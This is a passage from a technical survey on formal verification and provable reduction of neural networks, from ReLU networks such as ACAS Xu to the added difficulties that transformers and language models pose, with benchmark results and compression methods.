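A verifier may have to solve a linear program for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of states of the n ReLUs it has not settled. In an ACAS Xu network, about 4% of the 300 hidden neurons stay in one state over the whole domain, which leaves about 287 undecided, or about 10⁸⁶ combinations. In Lahav and Katz's slices, an average of about 98 are undecided, which still leaves about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations.

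Verifiers don't check most of these cases individually. After fixing the states of a few neurons, they recalculate the bounds, which often determines the states of many other neurons or proves that no case with those fixed states contains a counterexample.

Many combinations are also impossible, especially when the network has few inputs. Each first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary in the input space, and n such boundaries in d dimensions create at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 50 neurons and the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the maximum is about 2.4 million regions, compared with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations. With 784 pixels as inputs, all 2⁵⁰ combinations may be possible.

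The competition results fit this explanation. In one benchmark, the networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2. Five verifiers settled all 32 queries. The number of inputs and the size of the domain can therefore matter more than the number of weights.

### The sizes reached so far

The table shows the largest networks in the main experiments on provable reduction for which a time limit applied.

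| Method | Largest network | Domain | Time limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting dead neurons (NNSimplify) | 6 × 50 | Full range of 5 inputs | 4 hours per neuron | Deleted neurons stay below 0.01 |
| Removing stable neurons (ISA) | 2 × 800 | All images of 784 pixels | 3 hours per network | Equal outputs |
| Removing neurons that switch (Lahav and Katz) | 6 × 50 | One of 32,768 slices | 4 hours per query | Same label |
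| Merging with refinement (Elboher and colleagues) | 6 × 50 | Range set by one property | 20 hours per query | Upper bound on output |
| Merging and freezing (NARv) | 6 × 100 | Small region around one image | 10 hours per query | Upper bound on output |

*SimCert* handled a larger network, with 10,240 hidden neurons, but its guarantee is statistical and only 30 pixels could vary. Methods that compare weights, such as bisimulation and lumping, do not search over inputs, so they could process very large networks, but they would probably find few exact matches.

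These sizes partly reflect the solvers available at the time. By 2026, three verifiers could settle all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. When Katz and colleagues first posed these queries, some took days and others never finished. Repeating the NNSimplify experiment would therefore probably leave far fewer neurons undecided, but even settling them all could raise the share removed to about 8% at most.

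### What current verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues report results for much larger networks than those in the reduction experiments. Most of the queries below are about whether a small change to one image can change its label. The last column gives the best result for each benchmark, excluding one doubtful result for the vision transformers.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Queries settled |
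|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 100 times as many parameters as the 2 × 800 network that ISA reduced. But some of the VGG16 queries let only a single pixel vary, so success on them does not mean that a verifier could prove the network's neurons dead for every possible image. Verifiers had a lower success rate on the vision transformers, although these have far fewer parameters. That benchmark's organisers had removed images that were easy to prove or attack, which exaggerates the difference.

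The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, but this result is doubtful. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark contains few if any counterexamples, so it can hardly be used to catch a tool that wrongly reports proofs.

For small input regions, verifiers already compute much of what exact reduction needs. α,β-CROWN bounds the hidden neurons in order to bound the output, and these bounds identify many stable neurons with almost no extra computation. Over a whole domain, however, bounds computed this way are usually too loose to determine a neuron's state, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

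The competition also tested how extra switching neurons affect verifiers. A tool called ReluSplitter does the opposite of reducing a network by rewriting it as an equivalent one with fewer stable neurons. In the running example, it could replace h1 = x1 + x2, which is always on, with ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 1, which has the same value but needs two neurons that switch. The two best verifiers still settled all 120 queries, while two weaker ones settled 90% and 78%. Removing this kind of redundancy may therefore help some tools more than others.

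Direct comparison of networks has also become a competition task. A new benchmark of 50 queries, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", had no published description when the results appeared, but its name and format suggest that it compares networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries, proving 46 and refuting 4, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per query. The next best tool settled 40.

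Memory is another limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) divides the work of the verifier α,β-CROWN between two graphics processors. Splitting both the weights and the calculations cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB per processor but loosened the bounds. The loosening was negligible for shallow networks but reached 792 for a deeper MNIST network, far too much for a useful proof. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and saved 34% to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. When the verifier had to split cases, however, most of the memory went to adjustable slopes that it stores for each neuron, and neither method solves that problem.

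### What changes in a transformer

Mistral 7B, a mid-sized language model from 2023, has 7.24 billion parameters. That is about 52 times as many as VGG16 and about 95,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Some newer models have around a trillion. But even a small language model violates several assumptions behind exact neuron removal.

The activation function is usually smooth. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU is about −0.004 at x = −3 and 2.996 at x = 3. It approaches 0 as x becomes very negative and approaches x as x becomes large, but it doesn't equal either over any interval. A neuron whose pre-activation is always below −3 is therefore nearly dead. Deleting it causes an error of up to 0.004 times each outgoing weight, so an engineer can prove that the error is bounded,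 but not that the smaller network is equivalent to the original.

Many newer models use SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, and outputs u·g/(1 + e^(−g)). When g is very negative, the output is close to 0 unless u is very large. For example, if g = −10 and u = 20, the output is about −0.009. So the engineer needs bounds on both sums. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verification is at least as hard for smooth functions as for ReLU, and that its exact difficulty is unknown.

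Other parts of a transformer make its values depend on each other. An attention head uses softmax to divide its weight between the tokens. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly 0, and raising one token's score lowers the weight of all the others. If there are two tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of ½, and raising one score by ln 3 changes the weights to ¾ and ¼.

Normalisation has a similar effect. RMS normalisation divides each value by the root mean square of all the values in a layer. For the values (3, 4), it turns 3 into 0.85. If the engineer removes the 4, it turns 3 into 1. Even removing a value that is always 0 changes the result, because the average then covers fewer values. She can correct this change with a constant factor.

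### Why text is a difficult domain

A proof also needs a domain, and nobody can describe all sensible texts by setting a range for each input. The domain could instead be every sequence of tokens up to a fixed length, but GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every sequence. The paper therefore recommends domains with a formal structure, such as a regular language, a set of strings that a simple pattern can describe.

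Another option is to work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model. The competition's safeNLP benchmark takes a sentence, generates variants with the same meaning, and finds the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The verifier tries to prove or refute that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right label everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and refuting 662. But a counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence. The proofs also cover only the classifier, not the language model that produced the embeddings.

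### Redundancy in language models is mostly approximate

Engineers can remove or simplify some parts of a trained transformer with little loss in performance, but rarely with none. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) replaced the last of Mistral 7B's 32 blocks with a linear map, much as folding replaces a layer of always-on neurons. This cut the block's parameters from 218 million to 6.3 million and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.71. Replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151. Each replacement changes the values that reach later blocks, so a linear map that fitted a later block well before may no longer fit.

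Salfati also looked for directions in GPT-2's internal values that could be dropped. In the middle of the model, eight of the 768 dimensions contained about 95% of the variation, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions, with about 99.9% of the variation, still raised it to 145. Small variations can therefore strongly affect the model's predictions, so low activity on sample data is weak evidence that a part is redundant.

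*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, by Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), studies how errors spread when an engineer compresses or removes layers. It includes twelve theorems checked in the proof assistant Lean 4, but they do not bound the error of the whole network from input to output. The main theorem covers a single matrix multiplication. If W is the original matrix and Ŵ the compressed one, the error for an input x is at most the size of W − Ŵ multiplied by the size of x. This bound holds for any transformer, but it does not cover activation functions, attention or normalisation.

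To estimate the error at the output, Basu and colleagues multiply each layer's error by the growth factors of all later layers and add the results. Lean has checked the formula for two layers, and a short induction extends it to more. But the formula gives a true bound only if the growth factors limit how much each layer can enlarge an error, and the team instead measures how much each layer changes the size of the signal. Suppose a layer computes 1 + 100(h − 1). At h = 1 the output is also 1, so the measured factor is 1, yet an error of 0.01 in h becomes an error of 1. The team acknowledges this and calls its end-to-end figure, a total error of up to about 17, a diagnostic rather than a guarantee. Worst-case factors would give a valid bound, but their product is typically far above 10¹⁰.

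The measurements are still useful for choosing which layers to remove. The team ranks layers by how close they come to passing on an error without changing its size. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing any one of 21 of the 32 layers raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing eight layers together, chosen by the best ranking the team tried, gave a perplexity of 14.2. As with backup neurons, layers that are nearly redundant individually are not redundant as a group. Physically deleting layers made the model 1.22 times as fast.

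### Training channels to disappear

*Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal* (Duersch, Es-Sebbani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, GaugeLasso, that starts earlier, during training. It removes channels, the individual numbers that one matrix passes to the next.

It relies on the same exact symmetry as in ReLU networks, where scaling up the weights into a channel and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. The channel's importance therefore can't be judged from the size of its incoming weights alone. The team proves that the seemingly natural choice of penalising the product of the incoming and outgoing sizes makes training unstable, because it amplifies any imbalance between them.

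GaugeLasso penalises the sizes of a channel's incoming and outgoing weights separately and adds the penalties. If the incoming weights have size 4, the outgoing ones have size 1, and both penalty rates are 1, the total penalty is 5. Rescaling both to size 2 lowers it to 4 without changing the function, so training tends towards this balance. At the balance point, the penalty is an estimate of how much the loss would rise if the channel were removed. The penalty shrinks channels that aren't useful enough to offset it.

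The method deletes a channel when its average weight size falls below about one training step. This changes the network's function slightly, and further training compensates. Rescaling a channel between two matrices preserves the function exactly, but where the channel passes through one of the method's normalisation steps, rescaling preserves the function only up to a constant factor. The final network's accuracy is measured, but no proof relates that network to an earlier version.

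On polynomial division, 18 of 25 training runs produced networks with perfect test accuracy that needed a median of 187 times less computation than the original. A character-level language model shrank by a factor of 7.1 and slightly outperformed an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation as the shrunken one, with a perplexity of 2.61 against 2.65.

The same ranking was also applied to networks that had already finished training. On the division task, removing just the first channel pushed the loss above the allowed limit. On the language task, perplexity was 3.19 with the same amount of computation. Most of the savings therefore came from training the network to work with fewer channels. All the experiments used small models trained from scratch, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large model.

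### Possible ways forward

Training can also produce exact redundancy, as ℓ1 regularisation did for Serra and colleagues. But even networks trained to be easy to verify can become harder to verify as they grow. Ladner and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for provable robustness. At the smaller of two radii, widening the network raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of images, up from 6.6%, and the share it proved robust fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. At the larger radius, widening made little difference. Training for stability also doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

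Smaller input domains make larger networks manageable, as with VGG16, but each reduced network is then valid only around one image. For a language model, the equivalent would be a reduced model valid only for one prompt and a few rewordings of it.

An engineer could instead prove something about one component at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for the simpler, more readable networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a language model. They use a verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in's output and the original part's output. For one layer of GPT-2, using the verifier's bounds to train the stand-in cut the proved bound on this difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20 when the input changed.

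The same kind of query could compare a transformer's feed-forward layer with a smaller version, but joining the proofs is difficult. Ladner and Althoff want to cover every sentence made by swapping words for synonyms. Verifiers cannot yet track that set through the whole model, so at each layer Ladner and Althoff use a region built around the internal values of altered sentences. The guarantee does not cover a sentence whose values fall outside the region. An engineer who reduces a layer would also have to show that the resulting error does not push later values outside their regions, and bound how much later layers enlarge that error.

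Statistical guarantees scale much better because they only require running the model. If a neuron stays off for N inputs drawn at random from those the model receives in use, then with 95% confidence it switches on for at most about 3/N of all such inputs. With a million inputs, the limit for one neuron is about three in a million. In a model with 450,000 neurons, a limit that holds for every neuron that stayed off at once is about 16 in a million for each. Some competition tools use a related method, conformal prediction, which turns sample outputs into a range that contains a new output with a stated probability. As with *SimCert*, these guarantees offer little protection against someone who deliberately searches for an unusual input.

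AI systems might also write the proofs, but learned weights are harder to reason about than software because they lack the functions, loops and data types that a proof can follow. Someone first has to find a pattern that makes a short proof possible, and some networks may not have one.

Two researchers used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to write the verifier Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no incorrect answers. A better verifier doesn't make the problem any easier in the worst case, but an AI system could look for patterns in a particular network that a general-purpose search would miss, and record any resulting proof as a certificate.
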